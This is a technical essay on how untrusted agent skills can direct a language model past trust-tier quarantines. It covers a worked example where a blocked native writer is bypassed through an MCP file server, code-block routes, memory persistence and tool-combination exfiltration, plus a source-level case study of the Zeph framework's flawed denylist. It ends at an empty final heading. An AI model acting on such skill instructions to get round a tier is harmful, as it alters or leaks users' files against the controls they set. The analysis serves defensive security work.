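# Privilege escalation by low-trust agent skills that instruct a language model to call powerful external tools

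## Skills, tools and trust tiers in agent frameworks

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent combines a language model with an ordinary program, called the harness, that carries out actions specified in the model's output, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a request over the internet. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, works this way.

Since October 2025 users have been able to extend such agents with skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and data, that the model reads when a task calls for it. Anthropic introduced the format and released it as an open standard that December, according to an update to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts several dozen agent products that have since adopted it, including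 Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The paper also reports that the major community marketplaces publish skills without requiring a security review.

Some agent frameworks give each skill a trust tier, which determines which tools may run while the skill is in use. For example, a framework might block the file-writing tool or the command line for a skill from an unknown author. A skill written in prose instructs the model rather than calling tools itself, and the model may have access to another tool that has the same power but isn't covered by the restriction. In this setting, privilege escalation means that a skill causes an effect its tier is meant to forbid, even if the user has allowed such effects in the session as a whole.

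Suppose a user installs a skill from a public marketplace to summarise a folder of meeting notes. The harness quarantines the skill by letting the model read it but refusing calls to the built-in file writer while the skill is in use. The user has also connected the agent to a separate file server so that it can work with documents elsewhere on the disk, and that server can write files too.

### The path of a tool call

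At the start of a session, the harness assembles a list of tools, each with a name, a natural-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. The harness puts this list into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output, along with the conversation so far and any skill the model has loaded. The model then produces either text for the user or a structured tool call, which contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file path and the text to write there.

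A tool call has no effect on the computer until the harness runs the tool. The harness first parses the call and passes it to the tool gate, the code that allows or refuses each call. If the gate allows the call, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. If the gate refuses, the model receives the refusal as text and continues, often with a different call.

Choosing an action is therefore separate from enforcing limits on it. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the program enforces the permission rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program permits. The program checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking the user, then allow rules, and it applies the first match. A rule that denies a whole tool also removes that tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as one against certain shell commands,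 leaves the tool in context and blocks matching calls when the model makes them.

In the note-taking session, the tool list contains a built-in file reader and file writer, as well as the file server's own tools for reading and writing. The user asks for a summary of the week's notes without naming a tool, so the model chooses which to use.

### Native and external tools

The built-in reader and writer are native tools, which are part of the harness. External tools come from separate programs, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for communication between agents and tool servers. According to Li and colleagues, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N custom integrations before MCP appeared in November 2024. With MCP, a harness can get a list of tools from any compliant server and forward the model's calls to it. The server may run on the user's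 machine or remotely.

MCP tools are designed to be model-controlled, meaning the model can find and call them on its own based on the context and the user's request. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how users interact with tools, so the strength of that safeguard varies with the harness.

The file server in the example is of a common type. Anthropic (2026) lists a filesystem extension with fourteen tools, including ones for writing, editing and moving files. The user chooses which directories such a server may access. It runs with the permissions of the user's account, so in those directories it can do whatever the user could do by hand.

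An MCP tool's name need only be unique within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool called "search". The harness has to distinguish them, commonly by adding the server's name as a prefix. The native file writer and the server's file writer therefore reach the gate under different names, although they have the same effect on the disk. The harness needs a source other than the name to identify both as file writers. A server can attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but under the Model Context Protocol a harness must treat these as untrusted unless it trusts the server.

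### What a skill contains and when the model reads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file in a skill's folder, SKILL.md. The file opens with frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields. The required fields are a name of up to 64 characters and a description, of up to 1,024 characters, of what the skill does and when to use it. An experimental optional field, allowed-tools, lists tools that the agent may run without asking the user. The body follows the frontmatter and contains instructions in any format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates.

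These parts enter the context at different times, which the format's designers call progressive disclosure. At startup, the harness loads the name and description of every installed skill, roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the model matches a task to a description, the skill's whole body enters the context. Reference files come later, if the body points to them and the task needs them. Li and colleagues observe that the match depends on text the skill's author wrote. An author who wants the body loaded often can write a description that fits many requests.

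Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* describes the body of a loaded skill entering the conversation as a single message and remaining there across later turns. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it re-attaches the first 5,000 tokens of each skill the model has used, most recent first, up to a shared limit of 25,000. An instruction that the model read while summarising notes can still be in its context an hour later, during an unrelated job, which makes it hard to define "while the skill is in use".

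Accounts differ on how much authority a skill's text carries. Li and colleagues give an active skill the same authority as the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that a model gives extra weight. Anthropic describes the text as a message within the conversation, which suggests less authority, at least in Claude Code. Li and colleagues grant that the outcome of a conflict between a skill and the user depends on the model and the harness. The disagreement matters less for trust tiers, because on both accounts the model receives the text as instructions to follow.

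Loading a skill gives the model no new power over files or networks. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a skill runs through an existing tool for skills and adds no entry to the tool list. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no internal decisions. It defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R), where C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that maps what the agent has observed and done so far to its next action, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface through which an agent or another skill calls it. The policy π may be program code, a trained controller or natural-language instructions. In the note-summariser, it is a page of prose. Prose cannot write to a disk, so the model has to turn it into calls to whatever tools are available in the session.

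### Permission prompts, trust tiers and quarantine

A permission prompt is a request for the user's approval that the harness shows before a tool runs. For a shell command, Claude Code shows the command and a short description. The user can then allow it once, allow it and stop being prompted for commands of that form, or refuse it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, shell commands and file changes need approval by default, but reading files does not. The user can approve file changes for the rest of the session with one answer. One mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated environments. In another mode, an automated classifier handles most prompts in the user's place.

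An approval prompt, if it appears at all, leaves the decision to a user who sees one action at a time. A user who has asked for a summary may well expect the agent to save a file, and click yes. A trust tier is supposed to work without relying on the user's judgement. Its designer decides in advance which effects skills in that tier must not lead to, and the harness is supposed to enforce this.

A skill's trust level can depend on where it came from, whether anyone has reviewed it, or whether its files have changed since the review. The agent framework Zeph, for example, has four tiers. Its quarantine tier is for skills that are new, unreviewed or altered. The model can read these skills, but the harness denies some tools while they are in use.

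Other harnesses treat skills differently depending on their origin, without a full system of tiers. Agent Skills advises harness builders to consider loading the skills in a code repository only after the user has marked the project as trusted, since a newly copied repository could otherwise add instructions to the context without the user noticing. In an ordinary terminal session, Claude Code does not run commands embedded in the text of skills downloaded from the user's online account, though it does for skills the user has stored locally. It also cleans the descriptions of downloaded skills so that they cannot imitate the program's internal formatting. These measures control how a skill enters the context, while quarantine is more ambitious and is meant to limit what the model can do after reading the skill.

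How well that promise holds depends on the rule in the tool gate. The rule may be an allowlist, which permits only the tools listed, or a denylist, which permits every tool except those listed. The quarantine in the note-taking example uses a denylist that includes the native file writer.

### The threat model

The attacker here controls only the text of a skill, which the user has installed and the harness has put in a low trust tier. The agent also has tools that can write files, run shell commands or reach the network, because the user wanted them for other work. The attacker has no account on the machine and cannot change the model, the harness, the skill's tier or the tool servers.

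Li and colleagues assume a more capable attacker, who can also revise a skill after people have installed it, take over a legitimate author's account, inflate download counts and control the web addresses that a skill contacts. The less capable attacker considered here is a better test of a tier, because if a few paragraphs of text can get past the tier's restriction, an attacker doesn't need those other abilities.

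Li and colleagues also write *A* for the set of all actions available to the agent and *D* for the subset that a given skill declares in its description and frontmatter. The skill format does not require a harness to confine the skill to *D*, so an installed skill can direct the model towards any action in *A*. A trust tier is meant to restrict the skill to part of *A* without relying on the skill's author to declare *D* honestly.

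In the example, the description matches the user's request, so the model loads the body. The body instructs the model to read the notes, which quarantine permits, and then to change a certain file elsewhere in the user's folders, as if this were a routine part of summarising. The model tries to call the native file writer, but the gate blocks the call because that tool is on the denylist.

However, the instruction is still in the context, and so is another tool that writes files. If the model calls that tool, the gate doesn't find its name on any list and forwards the call. The user may see an approval prompt at this point, or may have already approved the server's tools. The file server then writes the file. The harness applied its rule correctly to both calls, but the effect that quarantine was meant to prevent still occurred. "Confused deputy" is an old computer security term for a program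 that a less privileged party leads into misusing its legitimate power.

The model may stop after the refusal, or recognise the instruction as harmful and decline, but the tier would not cause either outcome. A well-meant skill that asks for the summary in a new file beside the notes could also lead the model to make the same two calls in completing the task.

### Two neighbouring problems

A skill can also do damage through a script of its own. If the note-summariser shipped with a Python file, the skill's body would tell the model to run it, the model would call the shell tool, and the script would then open and write files by itself. The gate would check only the call that started the script. The script's source would never have to enter the model's context, since only its output comes back. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's rules on reading and editing files do not apply to a script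 that opens files on its own, and directs users who need that protection to a sandbox, a restriction that the operating system imposes on a running process. In Claude Code, a skill may also contain a shell command that the harness runs before the model reads the text, so the model plays no part in running it.

What a script can do depends on where it runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's hosted API but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, unless the user turns on the isolation that Claude Code now offers. Measures against dangerous scripts do not help with the note-summariser, which contains no script. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, so it does not cover a write that goes through a separately running file server.

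Hostile text can also reach the agent in something it reads, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose the skill is benign, but one of the week's notes contains a paragraph from an outsider's email with an instruction to alter a file. The attacker controls text that the agent should treat only as data, and many defences try to keep data from acting as instructions. Li and colleagues compare this to how databases solved a similar problem. A parameterised query sends the command and the values through separate channels, so no value can become a command.

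Separating instructions from data would not stop a harmful skill, even if language models could do it, because a skill's body belongs in the instruction channel. The user installed the skill so that the model would follow it. A skill can also tell the model to open a web page and follow any instructions there. The page's owner can then instruct the model too, and a review of the skill's folder won't cover those instructions.

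## Why restricting a skill does not by itself restrict the model

Trust tiers are assigned to skills, but the tool gate allows or blocks individual tool calls. Jiang and colleagues compare how developers govern the two, listing per-tool permissions for tools, and trust tiers, sandboxing and records of origin for skills. A harness with trust tiers therefore has to use a skill's tier to decide whether to allow a call that the model made, possibly for reasons unrelated to the skill. Operating-system designers faced the same problem decades before language models, in programs that act for more than one party.

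### A program with two sources of authority

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

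Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the operators, rather than to the customer's request or the code that wrote the output. When the compiler tried to open a file, it had no way to specify which authority to use. In the note-taking session, the model is in the compiler's position. The skill's author supplies the file name, and the user's file server supplies the power to write.

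Hardy also considers whether the compiler could have checked file names, and his objections apply almost unchanged to a denylist of tools. The programmer could not have blocked the system directory by name, because that name did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. Blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and each new one would have required another edit. The output code was correct until the operators granted the extra permission, so Hardy dates the fault to that moment. A quarantine denylist can likewise cover every tool that writes files until the user connects a server that the list's author had never heard of.

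The compiler's power over the directory is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, for example, a program presents no credential when it asks to open a file, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. In *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI*, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik applies the term to agents that run skills with access to a shell, files and the network. He writes that permissions determine how much damage is possible, not what is intended.

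The term "ambient authority" only partly fits an agent, because the model has to name a tool and so does select a power. But the call does not indicate its purpose or whom it benefits, so it looks the same whether it serves the user's summary or a stranger's side task. Once the call reaches the file server, the authority is ambient in the strict sense, since the server opens the file with whatever permissions the user's account has.

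Hardy and Miller's group both favour capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. The customer could not pass on a capability for the billing file without having one. Miller and colleagues add that the deputy must still remember what each capability is for. A deputy that can tell its capabilities apart but tries each in turn until one works may still become a confused deputy. A model that tries the file server's writer after the native file writer rejects its request is doing much the same.

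Capabilities have another limit that matters for skills. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk model a program with a slot for an adversary's code. They call the program free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every protected location, either the adversary's code cannot affect the final value or the adversary could have written that value directly. They prove that capabilities stop attacks in which the adversary supplies the reference to the protected location, as Tymshare's customer did. But capabilities do not stop attacks in which the deputy already holds the reference and the adversary only influences its use. In one of their examples, trusted code writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a true-or-false value that the adversary controls.

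A skill's influence is mostly indirect. The model already has the file server's tools, and the skill's text affects whether the model calls them and with what arguments.

### Lowering the deputy's permissions

A system can also remove some of the deputy's powers only while it acts for a weaker party. Felt, Wang and colleagues developed this approach in *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011) for Android phones, where each app has its own permissions from the user and apps can send each other messages. Permission re-delegation occurs when an app that has a permission performs a privileged task for an app that lacks it. For instance, Android's Settings app switched Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when it received a certain message from its own buttons, but it also accepted that message from any other app.

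The researchers surveyed 872 apps and found that 320 (37%) held notable permissions and had a component that other apps could call without a permission. These apps were exposed, but they did not necessarily contain a flaw. To find actual flaws, the researchers examined the 16 apps that came with the system and built working attacks on 5 of them, using 15 separate flaws. Their search tool probably missed others.

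Their defence, IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication), reduces an app's permissions whenever it receives a message from an app with fewer. If requester R sends a message to deputy D, then

P_new(D) = P_old(D) ∩ P(R),

where P is the set of permissions an app currently holds. A deputy with access to the camera, location and text messages that hears from an app with access only to location can then use only location. The reduction carries along a chain of messages, so an attacker gains nothing by going through an intermediary.

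Skills closely parallel this case, with the skill as the requester and the model as the deputy. By the same rule, loading a quarantined skill should cut the model's tools, native or external, to those the skill's tier permits. But Android delivers every message, so it has a record of the sender. It can also start a fresh copy of the receiving app to handle the message, leaving the user's copy with its full permissions. An agent session, by contrast, usually has one context in which everything accumulates.

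IPC Inspection also exempts replies. An app that requests something from an app with fewer permissions keeps its own permissions when the reply arrives, because many apps would otherwise stop working. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious reply could lead the requesting app to do harm, but they accept the risk because they consider it uncommon. This exemption would normally cover skills, because the model asks for a skill and the harness supplies the text in response.

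An older rule does cover what a program reads. The low-water-mark rule comes from research in the 1970s on military computers, where its purpose was to prevent the corruption of data rather than its disclosure. Every process and every file has an integrity level, a rank for how far others may rely on it. When a process s reads an object o, its level changes to

level_new(s) = min(level_old(s), level(o)).

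From then on, the process may modify objects and call other processes only if they are at or below its new level. The final object in any chain of reads and writes therefore cannot rank above the first, so untrusted data cannot reach a higher level through a series of helpers.

Under this rule, the note-taking session would start at the user's level and drop to the quarantined level when the summariser's text entered the context. After that, no tool could alter a higher-ranked file, whichever sentence had prompted the call. The harness would not need to work out what caused the call, which is a considerable advantage when the cause lies inside a language model.

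The drawback is that the level never rises again. A process that reads the wrong thing can lose access to files it needs until it restarts. An agent that loaded one quarantined skill could not edit the user's important files for the rest of the session, even if the user directly asked it to. The rule also requires every file to have a level and every write to pass through the checker. A file server that the gate treats like any other unlisted tool meets neither requirement.

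### Instructions without marked authors

All of these remedies depend on a record of where a request or piece of data came from. An operating system can keep this record because it carries each message and opens each file. In an agent, text from the user, the developer, skills and documents goes into a single sequence, from which the model computes its next output. The harness can mark a message as the user's or as a tool's result, and a model can learn to give some messages more weight, but the marks are further input to the same computation. A sentence in one message can still affect a call that the user would attribute to another message, and the call does not record which text led to it.

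Often no single sentence in the context would be responsible for a tool call. If the user says "save the summary" and the skill's text specifies the folder, the call depends on both. Rajani and colleagues define an adversary's influence on a small formal program by whether different adversary code would have produced a different result. With a language model, changing a few words anywhere in the context may alter the output, so a strict version of that test would count nearly every call as influenced. Felt's team rejected a related technique for Android, marking untrusted data and tracking it through a program, partly because the marks would spread until the system became needlessly restrictive.

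Skills add a further difficulty, because the user wants a skill to influence the model in some ways. Rajani et al. make an exception for endorsed code, in which a deputy intentionally acts on another party's behalf. A user who installs the summariser endorses its instructions on length and format, but not an instruction to change an unrelated file. Both kinds of instruction are sentences in the same document, and the skill format has no way to mark which ones the user has consented to.

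### A condition for containment

A tier can avoid judging individual sentences if it makes the forbidden effects unreachable. Let T be the set of all tools in the session, A the subset of T that the gate allows at a given tier, and F the set of effects that the tier forbids. For a sequence of calls a₁, …, aₙ to tools in A, with any arguments, let E(a₁, …, aₙ) be the set of effects that the sequence produces. The tier contains a skill only if

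E(a₁, …, aₙ) ∩ F = ∅ for every such sequence, of every length n ≥ 1.

In words, no allowed tool may produce a forbidden effect, and neither may any combination of allowed tools.

Suppose the session has 30 tools and the only forbidden effect is writing to the user's files. The gate denies the native file writer, the native editor and the shell by name, which leaves 27 tools in A. If 26 of them can only read but one, on the file server, can write, the condition fails. Denying more tools would not change this unless the file server's writing tool were among them.

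A reviewer who went through the 27 tools could find the one that writes and deny it too. Combinations are harder to review because 27 tools allow 27² = 729 ordered pairs of calls and 27³ = 19,683 ordered triples, before counting different arguments. Suppose the tier also forbids sending the notes to outsiders. A tool that reads notes sends nothing, and a tool that fetches web pages may look harmless for a skill that needs to check a date. Together they can disclose the notes, because a request for a web page can carry text. A gate that checks one call at a time cannot detect this, because each call is authorised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for authorised calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise.

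The choice between a denylist and an allowlist matters most when the set of tools changes. If the user connects another server with fourteen tools, A grows from 27 to 41 under a denylist, which Zeph's quarantine uses, and someone has to review the new tools before the tier is a meaningful restriction again. Under an allowlist of two reading tools, A stays at two. An allowlist can still fail if, for example, it includes the shell, which permits almost any effect because what it does depends on the command.

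The condition is strict because it depends only on what the gate permits, regardless of what a model is likely to do. A denylist that fails it may still prevent some harm, since a model may give up after the first refusal. But how much it prevents may change when the user switches models, whereas a tier that meets the condition gives the same protection with any model.

An empty A meets the condition, but the designer wants a set small enough to exclude F and large enough for the skill to do its job. Li and colleagues point out that a skill does not have to state what it needs, so neither a user nor an auditing program can tell whether a given confinement suits it.

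### The coverage, attribution and persistence gaps

So far A has been fixed, but in a running session the harness has to choose it, usually from the skills that it records as in use. Call these recorded skills K, and let I be the set of skills whose text is influencing the current call. For containment, each tier needs a sound list, K must include every skill in I, and the harness must combine the tiers of the skills in K correctly.

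The coverage gap is a flaw in the list A itself, which contains a tool, or a combination of tools, that produces an effect in F, as the file server's write tool does in the example. Closing the gap requires knowing what each tool can do, including tools from servers that the harness has no reason to trust.

The attribution gap arises because the gate has no reliable record of which skill prompted a call. Even with a complete list of active skills, the harness must still combine their tiers somehow. Suppose one skill's tier permits 20 tools and another's permits 12, with 8 in common. If the harness follows whichever skill loaded last, the model has 20 tools or 12, depending on the order. If it permits any tool either tier permits, the model has 24. Only the intersection, with 8 tools, denies everything either tier denies. The result of combining the tiers is the session's effective trust.

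*Conflux* (2026), an access-control design for agents, limits each call to the permissions shared by every party recorded as having influenced it. It proves that this confines the agent if the record is accurate, but the attribution gap makes that accuracy hard to guarantee. A harness can satisfy the assumption by counting every skill in the context as an influence, but this also restricts calls that had nothing to do with the untrusted skill. An attacker could exploit this with a quarantined skill whose description is broad enough to match most requests. The skill would keep loading and taking tools away from the user's other work. Felt's team anticipated the equivalent problem on Android and let apps refuse messages from senders that would reduce the apps' permissions.

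The persistence gap occurs when a skill leaves K but stays in I, so the harness lifts the restriction while the skill's text still affects the model's calls. In the simplest case, the skill's body remains in the context long after the job that called for it. If the harness ends quarantine when the model delivers the summary, an instruction to alter a file "when the user next asks for an edit" can take effect after the restriction has ended. Removing the body from the context only partly helps, because the model may already have restated the instruction in its own output, which does not carry the skill's label.

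A skill's text can also affect later sessions through the agent's memory. Li's group lists changes to an agent's memory and configuration files among the ways a skill can outlast a session. Felt's team considered a similar case on Android, in which an app stores a request and carries it out later, once it has its full permissions back. They set this case aside because they expected honest apps to do it rarely, and a dishonest app could abuse its permissions directly. That reasoning does not apply to agents, which routinely write notes to read later. An honest model can save a harmful instruction along with useful ones and follow it in a later session that has no quarantined skill.

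The problem gets worse when the main agent delegates part of a task to another agent. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) reports that harnesses place the delegated task in the new agent's context as a user-level message, so text that the main agent had only read can reach the new agent with the user's authority. Its experiments start with files in a code repository, but text from a skill could take the same path. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a worker agent that still holds a working credential for a tool after the user has cancelled the task, and another that can create a delegate with more tools than its own. The low-water-mark rule would require both the delegate and any saved note to inherit the quarantined level, which a harness can ensure only if it tracks levels across sessions and agents.

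### Whether anything escalates

Some researchers would not call any of this privilege escalation. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) treats a malicious skill as a confused-deputy attack and adds, "No privilege escalation is required". The agent's existing authority is enough. The harmful write in the note-taking session used a power that the user had granted, through a tool that worked as designed. Nobody gained administrator access, which is what "privilege escalation" usually suggests.

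A formal definition shows where the disagreement lies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses R for the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs. An agent is a confused deputy when (user, resource) is not in R but (agent, resource) is. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database might ask an agent with access for everyone's salary. The note-taking session doesn't fit this definition, because the user may write to the file. It does fit if the skill takes the user's place in the definition, because (skill, file) is not in R but (agent, file) is.

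That substitution makes sense only if a skill can have its own permissions. The skill format provides none that a harness must enforce, but a trust tier does, because assigning a skill to a tier means the skill may cause fewer actions than the user may. On this view, the skill escalates from its own permissions to the session's, even though the session gains no new permissions.

The established meaning of "privilege escalation" is the broader one, which does not require the system as a whole to gain a new power. Felt et al. call permission re-delegation a privilege escalation attack, and Rajani et al. say the same of confused-deputy attacks in general. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* applies the term both to apps that mislead a deputy and to apps that collude to pool their permissions. For agents, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026)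 defines escalation as an action outside a permitted set.

The objection is still correct for a harness without tiers, where a skill has all the authority the user has delegated to the agent. A harmful skill misuses that authority without exceeding any limit on the skill. With tiers, whether a skill has escalated depends on what the designers promised. The note-summariser escalated if they promised that a quarantined skill could not change the user's files, but not if they promised only that three named tools would not run while such a skill was in use. A maintainer who meant only the narrower promise can fix the problem by rewriting the documentation, but one who meant the broader promise has to change the gate.

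## Evidence from source code: Zeph's quarantine gate before and after repair

The maintainer of Zeph, an open-source agent framework written in Rust, changed its quarantine gate. Zeph's introduction presents it as a coding assistant, a chatbot for Telegram, Discord or Slack, and an agent that people can run entirely on their own machines. The *Skill Trust Levels* chapter of its official guide says that trust levels prevent untrusted or altered skills from carrying out dangerous operations such as shell commands and file writes. The source code of past releases is public, so anyone can check how well the gate blocked these operations in each one.

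### Tiers, defaults and the hash check

Zeph sorts skills into four tiers. Trusted skills are built in or audited by the user, and verified skills have passed a check that their text hasn't changed. Both have full access to tools. Quarantined skills are newly imported or altered, and they lose access to some tools. Blocked skills can't use any tools.

The gate treats trusted and verified skills identically, and the distinction matters only elsewhere in the program. Zeph escapes anything that looks like a markup tag in the text of skills below the trusted tier, so that a skill cannot fake the end of its own part of the prompt. It also excludes skills below the verified tier from a feature in which the model writes improved versions of skills.

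A newly discovered skill starts in quarantine by default, but a local skill starts as trusted. Local skills are those that ship with the program and those in any folder the user has configured for skills. A skill that the user installs from a web address with Zeph's command counts as coming from a hub, so it starts in quarantine. If the user instead downloads the same skill and copies it into a configured folder, it therefore starts as trusted, and the gate does not restrict it.

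Zeph detects changes to a skill using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. It hashes each SKILL.md when it loads the skill and stores the result with the skill's tier. If the file changes while Zeph is running, the new hash won't match the stored one, and Zeph moves the skill to quarantine unless the user has configured another tier. Zeph repeats the comparison when a user tries to promote a skill and rejects the promotion if the hashes differ. The guide describes hashing only SKILL.md, so a change to a script or reference document in the same folder would not demote the skill. The check also can't detect harmful text that was already in SKILL.md when Zeph first hashed it.

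Zeph places a quarantined skill's text in the system prompt, after a notice. The notice names the skill, labels it as quarantined and lists the tools `bash`, `file_write` and `web_scrape` as unavailable.

### Three exact names

In version 0.12.1, released on 25 February 2026, the gate's denylist had the same three entries as the notice. While a quarantined skill was in use, Zeph's *trust_gate.rs* (2026), the file that contains the gate, compared the name of each requested tool with the list and refused the call if the name matched an entry exactly. It passed all other calls to the general permission policy, which applies whatever skills are in use and can allow a call, refuse it or prompt the user. The policy prompted the user if they had written no rule for the tool.

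One of the three entries, `file_write`, had no effect because the built-in file writer was named `write`. A comment in a later version of the file reads "matched nothing (dead rule)". The gate in the note-taking example refuses the native file writer, but the gate in Zeph 0.12.1 would not have refused it.

The file had an automated test for this rule, and the test passed. It put the gate in quarantine, requested a tool called `file_write` and confirmed that the gate refused. But the test replaced the real tools with a stand-in that accepted any tool name, so it checked that the gate enforced its list but not that the tools on the list existed. A test that took its names from the tools Zeph registers would have exposed the mistake.

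The list missed external tools because Zeph adds the server's name in front of the tool's name. A `write_file` tool on a server called "filesystem" becomes `filesystem_write_file`, so even a correct entry for the native file-writing tool would not have matched it.

Zeph also still supported the method it had used before structured tool calls, which was to find code blocks in the model's reply and run them. A code block has no tool name, so the gate had nothing to compare with its list. In 0.12.1, the gate disabled this method only for blocked skills. A quarantined skill could therefore tell the model to put a command in a code block, and the ban on `bash` would not apply. The shell tool had some protections of its own, including a list of suspicious patterns that required confirmation, but these applied to every skill, whether or not it was quarantined.

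For structured calls, the permission policy limited the damage. A user with default settings would have been asked to confirm before the model could write a file through either `write` or the file server. The same safeguard applies to any skill, so quarantine added nothing to it. The request may also not have been very informative, because the gate took its text from the call's `command` argument, which is meant for shell commands. A call to write a file normally has a path and content instead, and in that case the gate passed on an empty string.

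Quarantine may even have never been in force in this version. The gate starts at the trusted level and stays there until another part of the program lowers it. In 0.12.1, the function that lowers the level was not part of the common interface through which Zeph's components reach their tools. A later release added it to that interface, which suggests that the rest of the program had trouble using it before, though the gate's code alone is not enough to confirm this.

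### Repairs in an unfortunate order

The three names were in Zeph's gate before the internal reorganisation described in the 0.12.1 release notes, and they remained through changes that should have prompted a review.

On 1 March, four days after 0.12.1, version 0.12.4 added native tools to create directories and to delete, move and copy files. It also added `fetch` to retrieve the text of a web page. Zeph's quarantine list did not change, so quarantined skills could use `fetch` if the permission policy allowed it, but not the similar `web_scrape`. The new file tools did check that each path was within the permitted directories.

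According to Zeph's changelog, the same release updated a different list, the allowlist of tools for Zeph's read-only mode, to use the tools' current names. The maintainer had every reason to notice that list, because an obsolete name in an allowlist blocks a tool that people need, while one in a denylist breaks nothing that a user would complain about.

The next changes came in releases between 1 and 16 March. One release closed the older route to quarantined skills as well as blocked ones. It was also the first of these versions in which the common interface could set the trust level. Its gate still had the three old names and still prompted the user about tools without a rule.

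In a later release from the same period, Zeph's gate skipped the permission policy for any tool without a rule when running in supervised mode, the default. According to a code comment, the policy was designed for `bash` and was wrongly blocking external tools and tools that supply information about code, and "trust-level enforcement above is sufficient". At the time, that enforcement consisted only of the three tool names, one of which matched no tool.

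This made the quarantine tier weaker than it had been in 0.12.1. While a quarantined skill was in use, the gate now allowed calls to `write` or to the file server's writing tool without asking the user. One of the project's tests, in which a quarantined skill leads to a file read, used to expect a confirmation request, but in this version it expects the call to succeed immediately. The maintainer may have wanted this for reads, but the same line of code also controlled writes.

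Version 0.15.2, released on 16 March, closed the gap for external tools. According to its changelog, the gate now tracks registered MCP tools and blocks all of them for quarantined skills. The changelog also lists a fix for a related naming problem in a separate policy feature, where rules for "shell", "sh" and "bash" had not all applied to the shell tool.

Zeph also gained a longer denylist with looser matching after the gate stopped asking, and no later than version 0.18.5. Some tests in that version describe external tools that the looser matching misses and the registry catches, so the maintainer may have tried matching first and added the registry when that wasn't enough.

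The table shows how the gate responds to a structured tool call while the session is at the quarantined level, with default settings and no user rules for these tools. The middle column shows the release that no longer prompted the user but did not yet have the registry.

| Tool requested | 0.12.1 | Early to mid-March 2026 | 0.18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bash` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `write` | Asks the user | Allows | Refuses |
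| `filesystem_write` | Asks the user | Allows | Refuses |
| `filesystem_write_file` | Asks the user | Allows | Refuses if the tool is in the registry, otherwise allows |
| `github_run_command` | Asks the user | Allows | Refuses if the tool is in the registry, otherwise allows |
| `read` | Asks the user | Allows | Allows |

### Matching names and registering tools

The denylist in 0.18.5 has ten entries: `bash`, `write`, `edit`, `delete_path`, `move_path`, `copy_path`, `create_directory`, `web_scrape`, `fetch` and `memory_save`. The gate blocks a tool if its name equals an entry or ends with an underscore followed by an entry. This suffix rule is meant to catch external versions of native tools, such as `filesystem_write` or `shell_bash`.

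Suffix matching works only when the server's author happened to end the tool's name with a word on Zeph's list. The comment above the list gives `filesystem_write_file` as an example of an external tool's name and describes suffix matching as a way to cover such tools. But a test in Zeph 0.18.5 confirms that suffix matching does not deny `filesystem_write_file`, because the name ends in "file". Zeph's own example configuration for MCP includes a server called "filesystem", so a tool called `write_file` on that server would get exactly this name.

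The rule can also wrongly deny tools, such as a hypothetical one called `fs_not_delete_path`, and the maintainer accepts such mistakes at the quarantined level. A false refusal makes a quarantined skill somewhat less useful, whereas missing a tool that can write defeats the purpose of the tier. Adding words to the list would reduce the misses, but nobody can list every verb a server's author might use for changing a file.

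The registry avoids the problem by identifying tools by their source, whatever their names mean. After its MCP servers connect at startup, Zeph puts the names of their tools into a set, and the gate blocks every tool in that set during quarantine. It blocks `github_run_command`, for example, because the tool came from an external server, even though the name resembles nothing on the denylist. The gate therefore does not need to rely on the server's annotations.

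The gate also blocks harmless external tools. A quarantined skill for summarising notes can have the model read them with the native reader but not through the file server. A skill designed only to search an external database will not work until the user promotes it, and promotion gives it access to every tool. Zeph has no intermediate tier that would permit only the external tool the skill needs.

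A user's approval cannot override these refusals. When the user confirms a quarantined skill's call, the gate skips the general permission policy but still checks the denylist and the registry.

### Tools that the repaired gate still permits

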